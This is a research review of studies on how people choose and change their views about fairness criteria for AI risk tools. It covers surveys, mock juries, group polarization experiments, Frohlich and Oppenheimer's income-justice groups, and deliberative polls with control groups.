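The limits people set were stricter than the 10% or 20% that AI developers and legal guidelines often allow. But the researchers asked the question without attaching any trade-off to a stricter limit. Someone who set a 3% limit and later accepts 10%, after learning the drawbacks of the stricter limit, may value fairness as much as before.

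Ten of the 26 changed their ranking of features after working with the criteria, mostly by moving one feature up or down. They had only thought aloud and answered a researcher's questions. If the same changes happened during a citizens' jury without a control group, researchers could easily credit them to deliberation. (*EARN Fairness*, by the same team, also collected individual rankings, but as a step before negotiation.)

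### How background facts and question order affect the answer

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied the background information in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. Their 85 participants, most of whom knew some machine learning, rated the fairness of cancer-detection systems for two racial groups. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78%. Participants then rated three possible final systems: 88% accurate for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B.

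When participants saw no separate figures for the two groups, or saw equal ones, they preferred systems with equal accuracy. When they saw a ten-point gap, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept it. They rated it above even a system that was 88% accurate for everyone, which made neither group worse off, though the evidence for that difference was weaker. Tong and colleagues think participants took the gap as a sign that the task was harder for one group, and that the first figures may also have anchored their ratings. Perhaps some participants also doubted that 88% for both groups was achievable. The cause of the gap also mattered. When the group with better results had 3 or 20 times as much training data, the preference for keeping the gap was no longer statistically clear.

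These participants probably had more stable views than most people. Of the 380 people who started the survey, the researchers kept only those who finished, took enough time and gave similar answers to two repeated questions. This sensibly removes careless respondents, but it also removes people who have no settled view.

Kandul and colleagues varied how they asked people to choose a criterion. In a laboratory at the University of Zurich, 109 science and engineering students judged an employment agency that had given coaching places to 88% of white and 67% of Black job seekers. Half chose from a list of four criteria: equal accuracy, demographic parity, equal opportunity, and equal shares of each whole group getting a place and then finding a job. The other half reached one of the same criteria by answering two questions: which outcomes benefit a job seeker, and whether people who would not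 find work deserve coaching as much as people who would.

When people chose from the plain list, equal accuracy was the most popular criterion and the one about places and jobs was the least popular. When they answered the two questions, 31 of 55 (56%) ended up at equal opportunity, and more people than before chose the criterion about places and jobs. The first question had three possible answers and the second had two, so three of the six possible routes led to equal opportunity, and someone answering at random would have reached it half the time. Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance helps people make more informed choices, but they acknowledge that the overall pattern was statistically indistinguishable from random answers. A group evenly divided between firm views would also produce that pattern. Organisers who break a jury's choice into steps should count how many routes lead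 to each criterion.

Participants also tended to overestimate how much others agreed with them. About 65% of those given the plain list expected their own choice to be the most common. For many people, the first effect of a discussion might be learning that others disagree.

### Feeling sure and understanding

Some of this instability may come from misunderstanding. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) presented criteria as hiring rules and tested people on them. One question was whether demographic parity always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it does not). In a first survey, 147 people averaged 6.2 out of 9 on demographic parity. In a second, 349 people each studied one of four rules and averaged 53%, after the researchers dropped questions that had worked badly. Seven of the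 nine original questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing on all nine could expect to score a little under half.

Equal false negative rates were the hardest rule to understand, and people with a university degree scored higher. In the second survey, people's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their score. In the first survey, 57 of 146 people admitted answering partly or wholly from their own idea of fairness instead of the rule they were given. If they say they like demographic parity, it is hard to know whether they mean the rule or their own idea of fairness.

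People who understood a rule better tended to like it less, although the correlation in the second survey was only 0.11. If learning about a criterion makes people notice its faults, a good briefing could lower support for every criterion before discussion begins.

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing how a job-matching system treated different groups on four measures, including demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. How well people felt they understood it correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with their self-reported familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). The employees and job seekers did about equally well. Scores were low, with a median of 40% before people carried out tasks on the dashboard and 43% afterwards. But 72% of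 the marks involved the dashboard's combined fairness score and only 16% were for explicit questions about the definitions, so people may have understood the individual criteria better than these scores suggest.

Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the system treated worst. Neither their test scores nor how well they felt they understood predicted success. Time spent on the task was the only significant predictor, although the successful participants were also younger on average. The dashboard displayed the worst-off groups prominently, so people could find them without knowing what the measures meant. The link with time is encouraging for a four-day jury, but the researchers did not assign anyone to spend longer, so the link may reflect careful people taking more time and making fewer mistakes.

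Verheyden and colleagues warn that group methods often treat strong opinions as a sign of deep engagement, though some rest on a misunderstanding. They suggest a short comprehension check before giving people's opinions weight. In a jury, a confident member who has misread equalized odds could persuade several others, and a questionnaire that measured only preferences would record their change of view as successful deliberation.

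### Forming, correcting or changing a view

Someone might choose predictive parity before a jury and equalized odds after it for several reasons. They may have had no view at first, picked an answer anyway, and formed an opinion later. They may have always wanted to prevent harmless people from being flagged more often in one group, and corrected their answer when they learned that predictive parity doesn't guarantee this. Or they may have understood both criteria and cared most about reliable flags, then come to care more about the harmless people who get flagged. Only in the last case have their values changed. Helping people form or correct a view is still useful, but it doesn't show that discussion changes what they value.

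We cannot distinguish these cases by measuring net change or individual change. Suppose 100 people choose between the two criteria. Forty have firm views, split evenly, and 60 pick at random, so the first survey shows about 50 for each. During the discussion, 40 of the 60 settle on equalized odds and 20 on predictive parity. Support for equalized odds rises from 50 to 60 and about 30 people change their answer, but nobody has given up a view. If the 60 had skipped the discussion and picked at random again, about 30 would also have changed their answer. Only a third survey would show the difference, because people who had formed a view would repeat it and people who were guessing would pick at random again.

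A study could ask people which criterion they prefer twice before the discussion and twice after it, with "no opinion" as one of the answers. Comparing the answers within each pair would show who had a steady view before the discussion and who had one afterwards. Each survey should specify the same system and the same personal feature, since Luo and colleagues found that preferences vary with the feature. The researchers could also give a random half of the people a version that stresses error rates and the other half a version that stresses the reliability of flags. If people are forming real views, the difference between the two halves should shrink after the discussion.

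To tell whether people have corrected a misunderstanding or changed their values, the surveys would need a comprehension test and a question about values that mentions no criterion. One such question, based on the worked example of groups A and B, is whether it is worth flagging eight more harmless people in B to spare ten in A. If a person's test score improves and their preferred criterion changes, but their answer to this question stays the same, they have probably corrected a misunderstanding. If they passed the test and gave steady answers from the start, but their answer to this question later changes and stays changed, a change of values is the better explanation.

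All these questions might make people think harder, so the control group and a group that received only the briefing would have to answer them too. The study would also need far more people than a jury has. If 60% of an 18-member jury started without a steady view, only about seven would have a steady view that discussion could change.

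## Laboratory experiments on groups that discuss questions of value

People who answer differently after a group discussion may have learned something from the others or may have given in to them. Laboratory experiments are a good way to separate the two, because researchers can control who meets whom, what participants know and how the group must reach a decision. The groups in these experiments discussed damages awards, political issues or the distribution of income, but none discussed fairness criteria for an AI system.

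### Answers that someone can demonstrate

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard introduced the distinction between informational and normative influence in 1955. They had students judge the lengths of lines after learning other people's answers, which were wrong. Students who answered anonymously went along with the wrong answers less often, which suggests that some of the conformity came from a wish to fit in (normative influence). But they still made more mistakes than people judging alone, so some of them probably took the others' answers as evidence (informational influence).

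Patrick Laughlin, another American psychologist, later arranged group tasks on a scale from problems with a demonstrable answer, such as a sum, to questions of taste or value. On a mathematical problem, one or two members with the right answer can usually persuade the others, who can check the working. On a question of value, the position with the most supporters at the start usually wins. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set out the conditions that make an answer demonstrable. The group must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer, and whoever has it must have the ability, willingness and time to explain it.

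Choosing a fairness criterion involves both questions with provable answers and questions of value. Jurors can calculate whether a risk tool can satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds together, and how many harmless people in each group it would flag under either one. Which criterion is better is a question of value, and no juror can prove the answer. Other questions are harder to classify. How much of the gap in recorded base rates comes from policing is a question of fact, but a jury may not have the data to answer it, and would then probably go with the majority.

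A jury could get even the arithmetic wrong. Saha and colleagues found that people did poorly when tested on a single fairness rule they had just studied, so many jurors might not recognise a correct explanation of equalized odds. If most of them misunderstood it in the same way, they could outvote the one member who understood it.

### Mock juries awarding damages

Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, tested whether the type of question a group discusses affects how its members influence one another. Mock juries in a civil case decided how much the defendant should pay. Some juries set compensatory damages, which cover the injured person's losses, so jurors could reason from the evidence about those losses. Others set exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, so the amount depended on how badly jurors thought the defendant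 had behaved. Some juries of each type had to be unanimous, and others needed only a majority.

Juries setting compensatory damages relied mainly on facts and arguments, while those setting exemplary damages relied more on normative influence, such as appeals to what the other members wanted, especially when they had to be unanimous. A jury on fairness criteria could therefore reason carefully about false positive rates and then press its last few dissenters to agree. Appeals to what others want can be appropriate, however. If the aim is a policy that everyone can live with, it matters how many people object and how strongly.

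The instructions a group receives matter, as well as the question it discusses. In *Effectiveness of Informational and Normative Influences in Group Decision-Making*, a later test of Kaplan's theory, participants exchanged notes with four other group members. The researchers had written the notes either to apply social pressure or to inform. Social pressure had more effect on people whose instructions stressed harmony and consideration, while information had more effect on people whose instructions stressed finding the best decision. Facilitators often open a jury by asking members to respect one another and work together. If they say nothing about getting the answer right, they may be encouraging members to give in to social pressure.

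The evidence is too mixed to conclude that juries should avoid unanimity. The Finnish groups that discussed nuclear power showed no more signs of social pressure when they had to write a common statement than when they voted by secret ballot. A unanimity rule can also protect people whom the group might otherwise ignore. *Political Deliberation*, a review by Myers and Mendelberg (2013), describes an experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues on how much women speak and how much influence they have. Women were much less disadvantaged when they were a small minority in a group that had to be unanimous, or a large majority in a group that decided by majority vote.

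### Two explanations of group polarization

A group that leans mildly towards equalized odds may favour it strongly after an hour's discussion. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, points out that researchers often use "group polarization" to mean either that the group's joint decision is more extreme than its typical member's earlier view, or that the members' own views, given anonymously afterwards, have become more extreme. The joint decision can shift without anyone changing their mind. "Extreme" also refers only to a position on the scale the researchers supply, for instance from −5 to 5, so a survey that offers only a choice between two criteria cannot detect polarization in any one person's answer.

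Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion can strengthen a group's initial leaning. According to persuasive arguments theory, a group that leans one way knows more arguments for that side. Suppose each of six people knows three arguments for equalized odds and one against, and no two people know the same ones. By the end of the discussion, each has heard 15 new arguments for it and five against. Even someone who weighed every argument fairly would then favour equalized odds more strongly.

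The rival explanation is social comparison. People have an idea of where they stand relative to others and want others to see them that way. Someone who thinks she is unusually concerned about false positives may discover that everyone else is just as concerned, and take a stronger position so that she still seems more concerned than they are, or at least not less.

If arguments cause polarization, people should move when they hear the arguments, even if they don't know who holds which view, whereas if social comparison causes it, learning where the others stand should be enough. Sunstein's later essay *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* cites experiments by Robert Baron and colleagues in which people became more extreme simply on being told that others shared their view, so polarization doesn't require new arguments. But Sunstein also suggests that agreement makes people more confident,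 and that confident people take firmer positions. On this reading, people are treating agreement as evidence, which is informational influence.

A balanced briefing gives a jury the arguments that a one-sided group would miss, but it does much less to counter jurors' wish to keep up with the group. Mixed membership and private votes are more promising for that.

Sometimes one side has an advantage in discussion whatever the group's starting point. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' awards were systematically higher than what their median member had favoured before deliberating, and according to Sunstein's essay, 27% of juries awarded at least as much as their most generous member had wanted. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that it is easier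 to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. Discussions of fairness criteria could be skewed in the same way, because it is easier to tell a moving story about a harmless person sent to jail than about a risk score that means different things in two groups.

### Liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They held small-group discussions in mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, so participants met only people from their own side. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. In the working paper of the same title, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie report that the division between the two cities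 grew significantly while opinions within the groups became more alike.

In their later article *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade and colleagues report that participants' anonymous statements of personal opinion also became more extreme and more uniform. A secret ballot at the end would therefore not have undone the effect. The participants were not necessarily persuaded by good reasons, because people may give the group's position in a private questionnaire out of loyalty, or because agreement has made them feel surer.

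The Colorado experiment had only 63 participants in a handful of groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also included no mixed groups, so it cannot show whether grouping like-minded people together caused the effect. At town hall meetings held around the same period, both liberals and conservatives moderated their positions, according to *Americans moderate views in deliberative democracy experiment* (2010), a report from the University of California, Riverside. But those meetings differed from the Colorado experiment in topic, format and participants.

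### Mixed groups and moderators

In a more direct test in Finland, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä sorted people by their views on immigration, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups, all with moderators. People who had been critical of immigration became more favourable to it even in like-minded groups, the opposite of what the Colorado result would predict.

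Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, cites this experiment among several which suggest that discussion rules, trained moderators and balanced information can curb polarization. This is plausible, but every group had a moderator, so the experiment cannot show how much difference moderators made. Lindell also describes a Finnish study in which opinions polarized against immigration, partly because the discussion groups included few immigrants. Participants' opinions differed depending on whether their group included an immigrant. By the same reasoning, a jury considering a risk tool should probably include people from the group with more false positives, and preferably more than one.

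*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts et al., 2023) reviews 80 empirical studies published between 1966 and 2022. Sixty-seven found that discussion affected polarization, with 29 finding an increase and 31 a decrease. The review counts studies without averaging the sizes of their effects, so this near tie does not mean that discussion makes no difference on average. It also combines studies that define polarization differently, as a whole group moving towards one extreme, as members moving apart towards opposite extremes, or as people coming to dislike the other side more.

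The results look less evenly split when the studies are sorted by how researchers ran the groups. The table gives the number of studies of each kind. The rest were inconclusive.

| Type of study | Studies | Polarization rose | Polarization fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only like-minded groups | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Only mixed groups | 42 | 11 | 23 |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 11 | 24 |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 14 | 4 |

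The table is encouraging for citizens' juries and deliberative polls, because both have mixed membership and facilitators. But the pattern is partly circular, because the review itself includes deliberative polls. Its *List of coded publications* contains Uganda's first polls and America in One Room. Sunstein also notes that deliberative polls do not systematically polarize participants, and credits the balanced briefing materials. Facilitators, mixed groups and briefings tend to occur in the same studies, so it is hard to tell which of them helps.

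Researchers' expectations may also have influenced the findings. About 59% of studies in political science journals found that discussion reduced polarization, but only about one in six in social psychology journals did. Caluwaerts and colleagues point out that political scientists usually expect deliberation to reduce disagreement, while psychologists usually expect groups to go to extremes, so studies with the expected result may be more likely to get published in each field. They also suggest that facilitators may unintentionally reveal to participants what the researchers hope to find.

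### Five students choosing a principle of justice

The experiments in *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) are the closest laboratory parallel to a jury on fairness criteria. Each group of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before its members knew their own shares.

The idea came from a disagreement between two theorists. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls had both asked what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximize average welfare, and Rawls that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that no theorist could work out the result of a discussion among diverse people by reasoning alone, so they held the discussions. They offered the students four principles:

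- Maximize the floor: choose the distribution in which the poorest people have the highest income. This is Rawls's principle.
- Maximize the average: choose the distribution with the highest average income. This stands for Harsanyi's.
- Floor constraint: guarantee everyone a minimum income, which the group must specify, then maximize the average.
- Range constraint: limit the gap between the richest and the poorest to an amount the group must specify, then maximize the average.

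In one practice problem, students had to apply the principles to four income distributions. The table shows what each of five income classes would receive, with averages calculated as if the classes were equal in size.

| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
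| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

Each principle can select a different distribution. Maximizing the average selects distribution 1, and maximizing the floor selects distribution 4. A guaranteed minimum of $13,000 excludes distribution 1 and selects distribution 3. A range limit of $15,000 excludes distributions 1 and 3 and selects distribution 2. As with fairness criteria, anyone can calculate what each principle implies, but not which principle is best.

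The students read short descriptions of the principles, ranked them and said how sure they were. They then studied the principles in more detail and had to pass a test before continuing. They ranked the principles again. Each student then applied a principle of their choice to four sets of distributions, drew a slip of paper that assigned them to an income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income. The slip also showed what they would have earned under the other principles. Finally, they ranked the principles a third time.

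The group then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average, and members could propose their own. The discussion ended when everyone agreed, by secret ballot, that they had nothing more to gain from it. Next, the group voted in secret, and a principle needed a unanimous vote to win. The researchers used the winning principle to select the distributions from which they paid the students, again assigning income classes at random. If a group could not agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random. Finally, the students ranked the principles for a fourth time.

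### What the groups chose and who changed their mind

Frohlich and Oppenheimer report 98 of these experiments, held at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Some left out parts of the procedure or changed the decision rule. Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 agreed on a principle. All seven failures occurred in Warsaw, where the organisers had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes and stopped them at the first deadlock.

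Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, unanimously or by majority, 63 chose a floor constraint, ten chose to maximize the average, and only one chose Rawls's principle. In the discussions, many students wanted to protect people from destitution without removing the reward for hard work. One student wanted to be rich but said, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

The private rankings show how far individuals moved. The table gives the number of students who ranked each principle first. The totals differ because some students did not complete every ranking.

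| Principle | At the start (414 students) | Just before discussion (409) | After the group's choice (409) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the floor | 40 | 29 | 17 |
| Maximize the average | 83 | 105 | 77 |
| Floor constraint | 237 | 236 | 287 |
| Range constraint | 54 | 39 | 28 |

Reading, taking the test and making choices alone led 119 of 414 students (29%) to change their first choice before any discussion. These changes nearly cancelled out, and support for the floor constraint hardly moved. Over the discussion and vote, fewer students changed their first choice (93 of 409, or 23%), but 65 of them moved to the floor constraint and only 14 left it. The number of students who were sure or very sure of their rankings also rose, from 311 to 350 of the 413 who answered.

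Another ten groups serve as a rough control group, because the researchers imposed a floor constraint of $9,900 on them without any discussion of the principles. Ten of the 50 students in the comparison (20%) still changed their first choice, almost the same proportion as among those who discussed. But four moved to the floor constraint and four left it, so 25 students ranked it first both before and afterwards. Discussion seems to have influenced which way people changed without making many more of them change. Fifty students are too few for a precise comparison, and these groups also skipped the exercise in which students made paid choices on their own.

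We would expect a shift in that direction if majorities win on questions of value. Well over half the students already preferred the floor constraint, and discussion brought others over to it. In the groups that chose to maximize the average, members had on average rated that principle highest beforehand. But groups that chose a range constraint had on average preferred the floor constraint before talking, so discussion must have changed at least some members' minds. One group decided to share all its earnings equally because, its members said, five people can trust one another, but they said they would never choose the same rule for a country.

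The group's choice was every member's own first choice in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups. In the other 56, at least one member preferred a different principle but accepted the group's choice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer call this political compromise. It is a respectable way to settle a disagreement, but anyone who counted the votes as changes of mind would greatly overestimate how many people the discussion had persuaded.

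### Agreement on a rule, disagreement about a number

The floor constraint was also the easiest principle to agree on because the group could set the floor wherever it liked. A very low floor makes the principle nearly the same as maximizing the average, and a very high one brings it close to Rawls's principle. Groups set floors from $2,000 to $24,000. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each North American site and almost $20,000 in Warsaw.

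Students' social and economic backgrounds did not predict which principle a group would choose or how high it would set the floor. However, members' average support for redistribution accounted for 44% of the variation in the floor between groups, and adding the location raised this to 57%. Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that impartial reasoning produced the principle and that bargaining produced the number. The line between the two is less clear than that, because people can agree on a principle with an adjustable number and postpone their disagreement until they have to set the number. Members of a jury on fairness criteria might likewise all accept "roughly equal error rates" and then find that some mean a gap of two percentage points and others a gap of ten.

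Early critics said that the instructions mentioned justice so often that students may have tried to please the experimenters. Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran a version with instructions that mentioned only committees and rules for dividing money, and the average floor was nearly the same ($12,413, compared with $12,125). In other versions they raised the stakes, or gave students a $40 credit and had the group decide how to divide losses, since people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. None of these changes significantly affected the floor. But each comparison involved only three to seven groups on either side, so it could have missed even a fairly large difference.

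Polish researchers repeated the basic experiment in Warsaw, under a communist government, with students who differed from the North Americans in age, finances and several attitudes. The results were more reassuring, with nine of the 12 groups that reached agreement choosing a floor constraint. Still, all the participants were university students, and the sums were tiny compared with the lifetime incomes that Rawls and Harsanyi had in mind.

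Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the groups' agreement on the floor constraint gives it a claim to ethical validity, partly because the discussions changed people's preferences rather than just recording the views they arrived with. But as Myers and Mendelberg point out, a change of opinion is weak evidence of good deliberation, since manipulation and prejudice also change opinions. The secret ballots reduced one source of pressure, but the students were still under pressure to agree because they knew the meeting would go on until they all agreed or gave up.

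The researchers also checked whether support survived once people knew if they were high or low earners. In some experiments, students corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons for pay. The researchers then taxed the high earners to bring everyone else up to the floor. Over three rounds of work and taxation, the number who ranked the floor constraint first fell from 68 to 66 of the 105 students. Students who had helped choose the principle ended up more confident in their rankings than students who had it imposed on them (4.13 compared with 3.67 on a five-point scale). The researchers tracked these rankings for only one session, so the results don't show what people would think a month later.

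### Differences between a laboratory group and a panel

Researchers can run many groups in a laboratory, which matters because the members of a group influence one another and so are not independent cases. Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied 98 groups, while organisers of citizens' juries usually run one or two. With so few, nobody can tell whether a verdict came from the decision rule, the choice of witnesses or one eloquent juror.

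These experiments usually allow little time for discussion. Of the 80 studies in the review by Caluwaerts and colleagues, 15 involved less than an hour of discussion, and only 17 lasted more than three days. A brief discussion gives people little chance to find the flaws in the majority's argument or to come back to it the next day. But longer contact could strengthen people's loyalty to the group, so it is hard to say whether four days would increase or reduce conformity. Nearly all the studies also measured opinions only immediately after the discussion.

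Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, warns that researchers usually give laboratory groups more information than groups have in the real world. This makes it harder to predict from experiments how a committee will behave, but it matters less for citizens' juries and deliberative polls, whose participants are also briefed. However, those participants usually don't have to pass a test before taking part, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did.

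A juror considering a risk tool also generally knows whether they belong to the group with more false positives, whereas the students had reason to care about the bottom income class because any of them might end up in it. An organiser could hide which group is which by calling them A and B and leaving out race. Jurors would then be more impartial about the error rates, but they could not discuss whether the police treat the two groups differently, which some of them would need to know before choosing a criterion.

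## Deliberative polls with control groups: how far opinions move and how long the change lasts

Deliberative polls give people more time than most laboratory experiments do, and several have included a control group and a follow-up survey months later. Participants in the polls in this section discussed subjects such as immigration, taxes, energy, elections and rules for online platforms. None of the polls asked people to choose among fairness criteria, so any lesson for that choice is by analogy.

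### Republicans and Democrats in Dallas

America in One Room, held in Dallas in 2019, is among the best-documented deliberative polls. The 523 registered voters who completed it discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The control group had 844 voters. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) analysed the 26 proposals, out of 47, that most sharply divided the parties. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of a 0-to-10 scale and at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other. In each party, most members who took a position were also on the same side of the scale as those at their party's end.

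Compared with the control group, the parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals, counting a Pacific trade agreement that both parties ended up supporting even though the gap between them did not close significantly. The table gives average support for five proposals on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after | Gap before | Gap after |
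|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 5.05 | 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 | 4.14 | 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 | 7.94 | 3.49 | 2.96 | 4.59 | 4.98 |

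Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who wanted the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. But averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, a little under a quarter. The gap also sometimes narrowed without both sides moderating. On refugees, Democrats became more firmly opposed to a cut, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

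Participants also felt warmer toward the other party, which they rated on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the controls' ratings barely changed. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary for the public, highlights a rise from 5 to 29 among the Republicans with the strongest policy views, a group of only ten people.

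The results for the other 21 proposals may be a better guide to how discussion would change views on fairness criteria. Participants from different parties moved significantly closer on only five of them. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that discussion brings partisans together because many have never seriously considered the other side's arguments. No party has a position on predictive parity, so a panel on fairness criteria would have no such partisan divide to narrow.

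To separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing, researchers in New Haven, Connecticut, surveyed participants halfway through an event, when one group had discussed only the airport and the other only revenue sharing. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, opinions on revenue sharing had shifted dramatically among people who had discussed it but not at all among the others. Information alone may have little effect on opinions. *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) cites an experiment in which a balanced film about genomic science changed no attitudes compared with a control group, either immediately or months later.

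### Ten months later

The researchers surveyed both Dallas groups again in July 2020. Fishkin and colleagues combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, participants had moved significantly to the left in four policy areas and to the right on the economy. By July 2020, much of this movement had reversed. Participants' scores still differed from their starting scores, but the long-term effect seemed to disappear once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded.

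An overall score could hide some lasting change. If a participant had moved left on refugees and right on the minimum wage, and stayed there, the two shifts would cancel out. But the result gives no reason to think that most of the opinion change in Dallas lasted.

Participants had gone home to a bitter presidential campaign and then a pandemic. Campaigns constantly remind voters of their party's positions, which probably sped up the return to old opinions. Fairness criteria such as equalized odds are not campaign issues, so a panel's views on them would face less of this pressure. Those views would also get less reinforcement, and members could easily forget which criterion protects whom.

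### Support for a rule that lasts for years

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a later reversal does not undermine a deliberative poll as consultation. It is meant to find out what the public would think while the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments, and officials can treat that judgment as a recommendation. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources.

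This reply has considerable merit. Courts do not reopen a verdict just because the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the opinion someone holds after forgetting the arguments to the one they held while they remembered them. The reply is most convincing for a single decision, such as whether a court should buy a particular risk tool.

A fairness criterion is harder to defend this way because it keeps affecting people for years. Suppose a panel chooses equalized odds, and a year later most of its members prefer predictive parity. Officials would then find it harder to justify the rule by saying that informed citizens chose it, but how much harder depends on why the members changed their minds. Their original judgment is still the better informed one if they have forgotten why false positives worried them, but not if they have watched the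 rule operate and dislike its effects. If they originally just went along with the group, their first choice deserved little weight even then.

A follow-up survey could help tell these explanations apart. Researchers could give a random half of the former members a short, balanced reminder of the arguments before asking the question again. If the reminded half returned to the original choice and the others did not, forgetting would be the likely explanation.

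For a long-lived rule, whether a new panel would reach the same conclusion probably matters more than whether the old one still holds it. Even if every member of the first panel drifted back to their old view, a second panel hearing the same arguments a year later could still make the same choice. Organisers could test this by repeating the event with a fresh sample. A fixed review date would also be sensible, since base rates change and a choice that suited the original figures may not suit later ones.

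### Voting and interest in politics a year later

Some effects of the Dallas weekend outlasted the changes in policy views. In October 2020, 91% of participants said they intended to vote, compared with 86% of controls. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them knew which parties controlled the House and the Senate. This knowledge had not improved by the end of the weekend, so they must have gained it afterwards.

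The most surprising result concerned voting intentions. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points among the controls and by 28.2 points among participants, a difference equivalent to about 12 in every 100 people switching from Trump to Biden. It is hard to attribute a difference that large to one weekend, and the researchers' own analysis explains only a small part of it. They estimate that the shift in policy views during the event raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two points overall, and by six points among people who had started slightly left of centre.

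Fishkin and colleagues also built a model of voting intentions from the control group's pre-event answers, then applied it to participants. The model predicted most participants' choices well. The main exception was again the people slightly left of centre, who favoured Biden more than predicted. It is therefore plausible that the weekend affected some votes and that part of the difference between the groups existed from the start.

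Lasting interest would be useful after a panel on fairness criteria because former members who kept following the subject might notice if a court changed its cut-off or stopped publishing error rates. But they could stay interested and still go back to their old preferences.

### How large the reordering was in the Meta forums

The largest controlled comparison comes from two online forums run with Meta on Stanford's platform. The 2022 forum, on virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls in four countries. Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the answers, and reordering by Kendall's τ, which falls as more people swap places in the order of opinions.

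| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that swapped order, per 100 | 38 | 35 | 34 | 31 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Participants reordered more than controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so the effect is very consistent, but it is small. Deliberation added two or three swaps for every 100 pairs of people. Controls, who only filled in two surveys, reordered more than 90% as much as participants did. A jury of 18 has 153 pairs. At the 2022 rates, about 58 of them would swap order after deliberation and about 54 without it, a difference too small to detect in a single jury.

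The gap looks larger as a share of the controls' τ. Survey answers are so unstable that even the controls kept only a modest part of their original order, which left little for deliberation to disturb. Relative to the controls, deliberation reduced agreement between first and second answers by about 16% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

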